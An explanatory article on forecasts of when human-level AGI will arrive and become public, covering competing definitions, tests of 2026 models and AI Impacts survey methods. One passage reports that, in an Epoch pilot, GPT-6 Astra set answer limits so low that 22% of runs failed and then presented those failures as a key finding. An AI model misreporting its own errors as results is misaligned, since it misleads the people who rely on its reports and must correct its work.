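# When human-level artificial general intelligence will be achieved and publicly available: forecasts and evidence

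## What human-level AI and public availability mean in these forecasts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across a wide range of mental tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess or only translates. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, independently coined it in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Researchers, companies and forecasting groups have since predicted arrival dates that are decades apart.

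Part of that gap comes from disagreement about how fast AI is improving, and part comes from people dating different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes between the development of a system with given abilities, its effects on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. All three are called "timelines". Public availability, when an ordinary person can use the system, is another event. So a date means little unless the forecast specifies which event it refers to and which humans the AI has to match, at which tasks and at what cost.

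OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Under the company's charter, AI counts as AGI if it works with a high degree of autonomy and can "outperform humans" at most of the work that has economic value. Reports differ on how firmly OpenAI claimed that the model was AGI. *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) reported that OpenAI said the model likely marks the onset of AGI. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reported that executives said only that this could be the moment. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here* (Horne, 2026) reported that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI, and that its president, Greg Brockman, was giving a personal view when he said "we're there". An announcement like this cannot settle whether a given forecast has come true, because each forecast has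 its own criteria for AGI, and few use the charter's.

### The standards, from lowest to highest

The lowest bar for human-level AI is the average adult, which itself needs defining. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses "a well-educated adult". It divides cognitive ability into ten areas, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, following Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of mental abilities that underlies nearly all the major clinical intelligence tests. Each area makes up a tenth of the score, and only 100% counts as AGI. Burnell and colleagues also use ten areas, though not the same ten, and define their comparison group more exactly, as a demographically representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. These adults do the same tasks as the AI, under the same conditions and with the same tools. Both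 groups leave out adults with little schooling, so neither is quite average.

One milestone that Burnell and colleagues describe is a system that scores above the human median in all ten areas at once, which most people would not do. If the ten abilities were independent, one person in 1,024 would. They are correlated, so the true share is larger, but still a minority. A system with excellent knowledge and a poor memory would therefore fail. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, reaches the same conclusion about the 2025-era systems that researchers had scored against the well-educated adult.

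Another standard compares AI with skilled professionals. The usual reference is the scale in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), also at Google DeepMind. An "Emerging" AGI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one beats everybody. "Skilled" means having the skill being tested, so Morris and colleagues compare an AI's English prose only with that of literate, fluent writers of English. By the same rule, an AI doing tax law would be compared with tax lawyers. The typical adult knows next to no tax law, so an AI that only matched the typical adult would be useless for tax work.

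"Levels of AGI" is more forgiving about breadth, though, because a system earns a level by reaching it on most mental tasks, even if it falls short on the rest. In September 2023 the paper rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging. It judged that Competent best fitted many older definitions of AGI, and that Exceptional was a better fit for OpenAI's charter. The charter's placement is debatable, since "outperform humans" could mean beating the ordinary worker in each job, a much lower bar than Exceptional's 99th percentile.

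Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a question put to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and proven forecasters. In this question, AI must reach the level of a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.

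A still higher standard is the performance of the best living experts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two systems of this kind for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, which would be enough to automate all white-collar work. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is narrower. It is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. An SAR need not be able to do unrelated tasks, such as teaching a class, so it does not represent a level of general ability. It matters to general forecasts because its builders could use it to develop better AI.

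The two highest standards come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) means that machines could do the same for every occupation. FAOL ranks above HLMI here because the researchers forecast much later dates for it. This is odd, since an occupation consists of tasks, and a machine that does every task better should be able to take over every occupation too.

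*When will the first general AI system be devised*, a well-known forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus, depends on a short list of fixed tests rather than a level on a scale. The copy of the criteria in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* includes a two-hour conversation with hostile judges and the assembly of a model car.

| Forecast | Standard | Physical work? | Cost limit? | What has to happen |
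|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus question | Checklist of set tests | Yes, one assembly task | None stated | Public announcement |
| LEAP question from Forecasting Research | 90th-percentile professional | No | At most five times the cost of human labor | Commercial availability, with most panelists agreeing that AGI exists |
| SAR, from Lifland and colleagues | Best human researchers, in AI research only | No | None stated | Existence |
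| TED-AI, from Lifland and colleagues | Top experts, virtually all mental tasks | No | None stated | Existence |
| HLMI, from AI Impacts | Every task | Yes, by implication | Cheaper than human workers | Existence |
| FAOL, from AI Impacts | Every occupation | Yes, by implication | Cheaper than human workers | Existence of the ability to build the machines |

Whether a definition includes physical work and how it limits cost can matter as much as the standard it sets. HLMI includes physical work, which requires robots, so a forecaster who expects highly capable software but clumsy robots could consistently give an early date for TED-AI and a late one for HLMI. An AI lawyer costing three times a human lawyer's salary would be within LEAP's limit but would fail the HLMI test, which requires machines to be cheaper than human workers.

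Only LEAP's question requires that anyone can buy the system, and it resolves when the panel agrees, which could be some time after the product is released. The Metaculus question resolves on an announcement, and a single successful demonstration is enough for the conversation and the assembly task, so it could resolve while the system is still in a laboratory. The other dates in the table are, at best, forecasts of when the wait for public availability would begin.

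### From a finished system to a public one

Public availability means that ordinary people or businesses can use a system without special vetting. A system offered by paid subscription is publicly available, while one offered only to a few approved security firms has restricted access. The release delay is the time between technical readiness and public availability, a process with five stages.

1. Technical readiness. A system with the required abilities exists inside its developer. Outsiders often learn of this late, which makes the start of the delay harder to date than the end.
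2. Testing. The developer, and sometimes outside evaluators, find out what the system can do and what it tends to do. Burnell and colleagues stress that scores on mental tests are no substitute for trials on the actual work a system will be doing, and that traits such as willingness to take risks need measures of their own.
3. Safeguards. The developer builds defenses against misuse and theft. Astra needed attention here, since it was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, as Horne reported.
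4. Distribution. The developer finds the computing capacity, sets prices and opens access to groups of customers in turn. OpenAI planned to give Astra to paying ChatGPT users, and to programmers through its interface for other companies' software, over about a week.
5. Legal clearance. The developer does whatever the law demands before a sale. That can be very little. At the time of Astra's launch the US pre-release review was voluntary and expressly did not amount to advance approval, while Europe had no pre-release check, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*.

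Much of this work can happen at the same time. During training, testers can start on unfinished versions while engineers build filters and reserve servers. Lawyers can prepare their documents throughout. Some steps have to wait for others. The last round of tests needs the final model, and if testers find a new danger, a defense against it has to be built and then tested. Public release comes after all of these steps.

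The delay is therefore the length of the longest chain of steps, so adding up the stages overstates it. Suppose testing takes two months, safeguards take three months but can begin one month into testing, and legal work takes two months at the same time. The public would wait four months, although the stages add up to seven.

Availability also differs from adoption, meaning actual use across the economy. A capable system can be on sale while most employers don't use it. Morris and colleagues give this as a reason to judge AGI by its potential, because a definition that required machines to have replaced some share of workers would mix technical progress with legal, social and ethical obstacles. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise warn that their score does not directly predict automation or the spread of AI through the economy.

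The survey's wording for FAOL covers occupations for which machines "could be built", so the milestone would be met if every job could be automated, even if nobody had yet lost one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, conflicts with that wording when it describes FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment".

### Reading the probabilities

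Careful forecasters spread the probability of an event over many years. They usually express this as a cumulative probability, the chance that the event has happened by a given date, which never falls as the date moves later. For example, a forecaster might give an AI milestone an 80% chance of arriving within 75 years.

| Years from now | Chance by then, if the milestone arrives within 75 years | Chance by then, overall |
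|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 20% |
| 10 | 50% | 40% |
| 25 | 75% | 60% |
| 75 | 100% | 80% |

The middle column is a conditional forecast, which assumes that the milestone will arrive. Its median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, is 10 years away. Its interquartile range, the span between the 25% and 75% dates, runs from 5 to 25 years. The right-hand column expresses the same beliefs without that assumption, by multiplying every figure by 0.8. Its median is about 17 or 18 years away, if the chance rises evenly between the rows, and its interquartile range runs from about 6 to about 62 years. LEAP's dates for AGI are conditional, because panelists first gave the chance that the event happens this century and then dated it on the assumption that it does.

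The most likely single year, or mode, is also different from the median. In the right-hand column, each of the first ten years has a 4% chance and each of the next fifteen has about 1.3%, so the most likely year falls in the first decade but the median falls later. Many readers of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, confused the two. The writers later added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

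A panel's median forecast is the median of its members' own medians. If three panelists' medians are 5, 10 and 40 years away, the panel's median is 10 years, which doesn't show that one panelist said 40. Surveys may instead combine each person's whole probability curve. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how this is done for the AI Impacts surveys in two steps, both of which involve judgment: fitting a smooth curve to each person's few pairs of years and probabilities, then merging the curves.

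The way a question is phrased also affects the forecast. A survey can ask for the chance of reaching the milestone within ten years, or for the year by which that chance reaches 50%. The answers should be consistent, since both are points on the same probability curve, but they were not in the 2023 survey, where the phrasing shifted the results a great deal. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes this in explaining why its team did not simply defer to the experts.

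Other conditions concern the state of the world. AI Impacts told respondents to the HLMI question to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", and Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown of AI development. Suppose the 40% in the table rested on that second assumption. If the forecaster thinks a slowdown has a 25% chance of happening and would cut the ten-year figure to 8%, her overall ten-year figure is 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 8% = 32%. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause in the same article, and their dates would no longer apply if it happened.

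## Tests of current systems against human performance

If AI already matches a typical adult at mental work, only standards above the average human still need forecasts. Whether it does depends largely on whether it must match adults in most mental abilities or in all of them. The best models of late 2026 very probably outdo a typical adult at most mental tasks that a person can finish in one sitting at a computer. The evidence that they do so across every mental ability is much weaker, and the most likely exceptions are remembering new things and learning from experience.

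### A score against the well-educated adult

The most direct measurement comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who divided each of their ten areas into narrower abilities and gave each ability a share of the area's ten points. They adapted the tasks from tests that psychologists use on people. Their test is a list of tasks rather than a fixed dataset, so testers mark the answers by hand and can use better tests as they appear. Some questions are very easy, such as which letter is missing from "do_r" or whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. Others involve finding a path through a maze in a picture or deciding whether two short tunes are the same. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models released two years apart.

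| Area (10 points each) | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a document, finding typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar puzzles | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding a list in mind and reordering it | 2 | 4 |
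| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing known facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Noticing what is wrong in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 fell 43 points short of AGI. Long-term memory storage accounts for ten of those points, so perfect storage would have raised the total only to 67. GPT-5 lost another seven points on speed and six each on working memory, retrieval and vision. Storage, retrieval and speed did not improve between the two models. In retrieval, both models got four of the six points for fluency and none of the four for avoiding hallucinations, which are invented facts stated with confidence. In working memory, GPT-5 got full marks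 for text, none for sound, and one point out of four for images and video.

The storage tests all involve a delay. A tester might ask for the name of someone introduced to the model yesterday, the main conflict in a film from last weekend, or a balance sheet in the format the office agreed on earlier in the week. A language model's internal parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so it retains nothing from earlier conversations unless extra software saves notes and feeds them back in.

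*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticizes the use of a plain average, in which a high score in mathematics can make up for having no memory. Another common average, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, would give GPT-5 zero instead of 57%. This difference is a good reason not to read 57% as a bit more than halfway to AGI.

The larger problem is that the scores date from 2025, and some of the gaps have probably narrowed since then. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still took its figures from the same table. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged that the failings of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, were no longer a matter of simple errors or hallucinations. That is one experienced user's impression, and a fresh scoring of all ten areas would be much better evidence.

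### The argument that AGI is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February, that it does. They begin with Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass as human in written conversation, and argue that Turing would have accepted today's AI as intelligent. They also cite the breadth of the best systems, which do many of the clever things people do across many kinds of problem. In its summary, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosophy news site Daily Nous quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent machines exist, if people make fair comparisons and drop their bias toward the human way of doing things.

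The demand for a fair comparison is partly justified, because someone with severe amnesia might score zero on long-term memory storage, and few would say that this person lacked general intelligence. But that person would struggle to do most jobs, and much of the interest in when AGI will arrive comes from how AI might affect jobs.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, objects that Chen and colleagues treat "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same thing. Competence at many kinds of problem may be enough for general intelligence in the everyday sense, but the forecasts compared in the previous section each require a stated level of performance. A reader could therefore accept everything in the *Nature* comment without changing any of the forecast dates.

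Another objection is that humans and language models should not be treated as black boxes and compared only by their outputs. The concept of intelligence comes from human minds, which nobody fully understands, whereas engineers built the models and know that they work by predicting text. This objection may have philosophical merit, but it has little bearing on the forecast dates, because the forecasts concern what AI can do, not how it works.

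Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, comes close to agreeing that AGI has arrived, though he uses a more demanding definition, AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". In one trial he told the model to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers about public projects before they go out to bid, then read the agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce sample issues. He would have been impressed by the same plan from a team of MBA students. But he stopped the trial before launch, so it did not show that the model could run the business.

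In another trial, Fable 5.2 rebuilt a notoriously hard 1941 literature course by the poet W. H. Auden as a website. Mollick thought this would have taken months of human work, and his checks found no major errors. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game with bells to ring. Each problem took minutes to fix once he pointed it out, but the model had identified none of them on its own.

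Mollick picked and ran these trials himself, without scoring them. They are still fairly good evidence about the average-human standard, because the shortcomings he describes are relative to experts. A typical adult could not have produced either the business plan or the course.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, made a harder comparison by giving models tasks that its own employees do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published on November 17, reported that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task.

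Epoch had described the setup in October, when it published results for slightly older models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help. The score was the share of items met on a checklist of what Epoch would expect from a person doing the task. A score of 100% meant that Epoch would be content to automate the task.

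In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. In November, Hong put GPT-6.2 Astra at 65% and Fable 5.2 at 82%. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's model improved by 17 points between them and OpenAI's did not improve. But the two newer models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI).

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that 65% is still a failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted them, and somebody would have had to find the mistakes. The rubric items that the models met may also have been the easier ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding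 about the models. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart where an Epoch designer made a simple one.

The November models had similar trouble with judgment. On research tasks they reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings, according to Hong. They also preferred their own output to better human work. The best result was in data center analysis, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

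The study is good evidence that the models fall short of skilled professionals, at least at Epoch, but weak evidence about how they compare with an average human. Epoch's employees are specialists, and a typical adult given a new hire's briefing would probably fail all of these tasks too. The choice of tasks also limits the study. Before the October round, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers remove the tasks that AI passes, the result will stay at zero tasks passed for longer than it should.

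Other tests rank the same models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Assessments of a model's coding ability also depend on the tester and the tasks. After heavy use of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, the newsletter Latent Space was convinced that it was a fully capable AI engineer. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found it behind Fable 5.1 on software tests and ahead of every other model in mathematics.

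Results from earlier in 2026, for models that have since been replaced, show the same gap between partly and fully successful work. In June, Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, tested them on long office projects with thousands of messy files. Claude Fable 5 did best, but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that Fable 5 did 15.8% of a set of freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. The best system scored 2.5% when the test was released. Because scores are rising that fast, mid-2026 figures are a poor guide to what AI could do in December.

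### Memory, learning on the job and physical work

Epoch's one-attempt design, like most benchmarks, does not measure whether a system learns from its mistakes, as new employees usually do over their first weeks on the job. The group built a separate test in which models play a complex board game repeatedly. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that AI struggled to learn from the experience, but the current models came out later.

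Newer evidence concerns a related but different ability, handling unfamiliar problems. Mantell and Stewart describe trials with the strategy video game *Slay the Spire*, in which GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty and 17% at the hardest. Because the game is nearly ten years old and the model could have learned a lot about it in training, Epoch's researchers also tested Astra on the sequel, released in 2026. It won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's. Top human players win an estimated 85% of runs at the original's hardest setting and 95% at the sequel's. Astra can evidently cope with a fairly new game, but these win rates don't show whether it improves by playing.

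Poor memory also causes trouble in practice. Andon Labs, an AI startup, put a version of Claude in charge of a San Francisco shop with human staff. According to Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), Claude eventually fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had been slow to act because the employee handbook had dropped out of its working memory. The account, from August, does not specify the version of Claude, so it does not show how common the problem is in the newest models.

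This is the most serious reply to the claim that AGI is already here. A typical adult remembers yesterday without aids, so memory belongs in even the lowest human standard. It is less clear how to count the notes and files that developers now attach to their models. People use notebooks too, but they also remember writing in them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out a similar ambiguity in the ten-area definition, which does not state whether performing well when prompted is enough.

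Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory areas of the theory they used, including touch, smell and bodily movement, and Mollick's definition also excludes physical work. Poor performance by robots would disprove a claim that machines can do everything people can do, but it has no bearing on whether AI matches people at mental tasks.

### Why high marks on single tests settle neither side

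OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published when the model launched in September, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that hardly any adult could attempt, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning. The reported score was lower on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, where the model completed 72.6% of tasks at roughly 40 minutes per task.

AI systems' abilities are much more uneven than people's, which tend to go together. A brilliant mathematician can almost certainly fill in a form, but the same can't be assumed of an AI system that excels at mathematics. A high score on one test is therefore good evidence about similar tasks but poor evidence about others. According to MindStudio, the team behind ARC-AGI-3 cautioned that a near-perfect score on the test does not prove general intelligence. MindStudio also noted that OpenAI's chart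 compared Astra's result with those of older models run under less favorable conditions.

Hong and colleagues give three more reasons for caution. Benchmark designers often base the difficulty on what earlier AI could do rather than what people can do. They prefer tasks that are easy to grade, which leaves out much of what makes real work hard. And developers sometimes train their models for the test.

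Low scores don't settle whether a system is AGI either. Failure in one area rules out AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition but not under Morris and colleagues'. A low score may also reflect a standard that few people would meet, such as Epoch's. Testing the average-human standard properly would require comparing systems with ordinary adults, as Burnell and colleagues propose, and spreading the tasks over days or weeks so that memory and learning count.

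## Surveys of AI researchers

The largest regular survey of AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) combined the 2023 responses and got a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of FAOL by 2116. The two milestones are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap between the dates is a good reason not to take either date very literally.

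Both milestones are also far above average human ability. A machine that beat human workers at every task would also match a typical adult, so anyone who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 should give the average-human standard at least a 50% chance by then. These answers don't show how much earlier machines might meet the lower standard.

### Who takes part

For the 2023 wave, AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers, everyone it could find contact details for who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Of those contacted, 2,778 people, or 15%, answered, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The 2016 and 2022 waves had covered only two conferences.

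A low response rate biases a survey if the people who answer have different views from those who don't. AI Impacts tried to limit this bias by describing the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress", sending many reminders, and paying about 2,000 people $50 each. Some people still left after looking at the first questions, but 95% of those who answered anything reached the last page.

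A common concern is that people worried about AI are more likely to take part. A commenter on *2022 AI expert survey results*, a forum post, noticed that the 2022 survey prominently carried the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI, and asked whether this had affected who responded. AI Impacts has since reported that different logos get similar response rates. Only about 10% of the 2023 respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median risk of human extinction as everybody else, which is reassuring about the extinction figures but only indirect evidence about the forecast dates.

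AI Impacts linked only one response bias to the dates, and it made the survey's forecast slightly later rather than earlier. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did. Even if half of the invitees had studied in Asia, correcting for their lower response rate would move the average date by less than a year.

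A bigger concern is that sampling by recent publications leaves out staff at the leading AI companies who no longer publish, and they may know the most about unreleased systems. Grace and colleagues also point out that their respondents are experts in AI research and may have no particular skill at forecasting. Unlike the Forecasting Research Institute, which includes superforecasters on its panel, AI Impacts did not select anyone for a good forecasting record.

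### The questions and the dates

The HLMI question was when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the FAOL question was the same but about every occupation. The instructions for both were to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption".

Neither date is therefore a forecast of when anyone will be able to buy such machines. FAOL requires only that they could be built, so they might not be technically ready until after the forecast date.

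Only the HLMI question included the assumption that nothing seriously disrupts science. Allowing for disasters such as a world war should make the HLMI date somewhat later than 2047.

| Wave | Respondents | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | More than 60 years after HLMI |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace (2022) first reported the 2022 survey's date for a 50% chance of HLMI as 2059, and small changes to the code and data cleaning later moved it to 2060. The date had barely changed since the 2016 survey. In the 2023 survey it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, while the date for a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027.

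The 2023 wave took place in the autumn, after the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so a real change of opinion would not be surprising. AI Impacts had also just added four publication venues to its sample, which could explain the change, but Grace and colleagues found that the extra venues had no notable effect on opinion.

It is less clear what the researchers had changed their minds about. AI Impacts also asks when AI will be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and 32 of these questions appeared in both years. On average, the forecast dates for these tasks moved one year earlier, though 11 moved later. Most of the tasks were already forecast to be less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move than the HLMI date. Even so, the respondents seem to have become much more optimistic about AI in general than about most of the specific tasks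 it would have to do.

For the 2024 wave, AI Impacts has announced results from 1,580 researchers under a title that ends "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The announcement indicates that expectations moved earlier again, but it gives no year for HLMI or FAOL, so the size of the shift is unclear. At the end of October 2025, AI Impacts was still describing the results as coming soon, though the forecasts were by then at least ten months old.

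### How the answers become one date

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and a computer filled in the rest of the probability curve. Half of the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and, for each, gave the number of years until the milestone would be that likely. The other half received three periods (10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI) and, for each, gave the probability that the milestone would be feasible by then.

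The next step is to draw a smooth curve near each person's three points. Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, whose cumulative curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and rises towards 100%. The chance that the milestone has arrived within *t* years is

F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx

where *k* sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it over a longer or shorter period, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. The computer tries different values of *k* and θ to make the squared differences between the curve and the person's three probabilities as small as possible.

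Suppose there are only two respondents, Ana and Ben, who give the median answers to the HLMI question as Adamczewski lists them. Ana, who is asked for years, answers 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. A gamma curve with *k* = 1.5 and θ = 17 fits her answers very closely, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at those years. Ben, who is asked for probabilities, answers 10% for 10 years, 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. His answers are harder to fit, and about the best gamma curve, with *k* = 1.3 and θ = 40, gives 12%, 26% and 51%.

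The last step is to take the mean of the two curves at every date.

| Years after the survey | Ana's curve | Ben's curve | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 12% | 18% |
| 20 | 50% | 26% | 38% |
| 27 | 63% | 36% | 50% |
| 40 | 81% | 51% | 66% |

The combined forecast reaches a 50% probability about 27 years after the survey, or in 2050 if the survey took place in 2023. Grace and colleagues combined 1,714 people's answers to the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the same way and got 2047.

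A few people name enormous numbers of years, which distort the average. Adamczewski found that the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. Averaging probabilities instead limits the influence of any one person, because probabilities can't go above 100%.

Adamczewski also found faults in the method. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through three points. One respondent thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the probability at 99.98%. Adamczewski judged that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. But when he replaced them with curves that went through every point, the combined forecast hardly changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

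The choice between the mean and the median matters more. If four researchers give a milestone a 1% chance by some date and a fifth gives it 60%, the mean is about 13% and the median is 1%. The FAOL answers were often this lopsided. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority gave very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones. For 2080 and 2100, one large group answered near zero and another near 100%, so the mean for those years is a probability few people would have given.

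The HLMI answers were less polarized but still varied widely. Among people asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, 15% put it at 4% or less and another 15% put it at 75% or more. Researchers may not realize how much they disagree. When AI Impacts asked how far their own view of HLMI's timing differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% answered "Not much" and only 10% "A lot". The narrow band around the average on the published charts can also hide the disagreement, because it shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion, and most individual forecasts fall well outside it.

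### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in two ways, randomly assigning researchers to name either years for given probabilities or probabilities for given years. Grace and colleagues combined each group's answers separately and found a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years in the group that named years, and after 34 years in the group that named probabilities. Because the assignment was random, the form of the question was the only systematic difference between the groups.

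The wording of the question also affected forecasts for easier milestones. When respondents were asked for the chance that machines could fully take over a retail salesperson's work by 2043, the median answer was 50%. Among those asked instead for the year when the chance would reach 50%, only about 15% named 2043 or later.

Grace and colleagues have seen this effect in every wave and do not know which form of the question is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. One plausible cause is that asking for the year of a 90% chance implies that the chance will get that high. Someone who doubts this can answer 0% when asked for probabilities, but has to give an extremely large number when asked for a year. Listing periods of 10, 20 and 40 years in the other version could also encourage people to spread their probabilities over those periods, whatever they believed beforehand.

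Whatever the cause, the equal weighting is a compromise, and no evidence favors the midpoint. Using only the first group's answers would put HLMI at 2040, and using only the second's would put it at 2057. The forecast has shortened since 2022 in either case, because even the second group's 34 years is less than the 37 years that both groups combined gave in 2022.

Another difficulty for FAOL is that the periods stopped at 50 years, and the median answer for 50 years was only a 10% chance. Half of the respondents to this question therefore gave no direct information about anything after 2073, and their part of the forecast for 2116 comes from extending the fitted curves for another four decades. Adamczewski's tests with other kinds of curve suggest that the late date is not due to the gamma distribution, but fitting any smooth curve requires some assumption about those decades.

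### Why "every task" comes so long before "every occupation"

In each of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 waves, the FAOL date was more than 60 years later than the HLMI date, although the two should be close together. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts chose the groups at random, so they should have had similar beliefs.

The median answers before any curve fitting, which Adamczewski also lists, already show the gap.

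| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

Aggregation therefore did not cause the gap, and neither did the form of the question, since the gap appears both among respondents who named years and among those who named probabilities. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason, but they suggest several possible explanations.

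Allowance for disasters is probably not the main reason the FAOL forecasts were lower than the HLMI forecasts. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue undisturbed, so the FAOL respondents may have allowed for disruptions. But to lower a 30% chance within 20 years to 2%, the typical researcher would have had to see about a 93% chance of a disruption that prevented full automation. Few people can have been that pessimistic about the next two decades of science.

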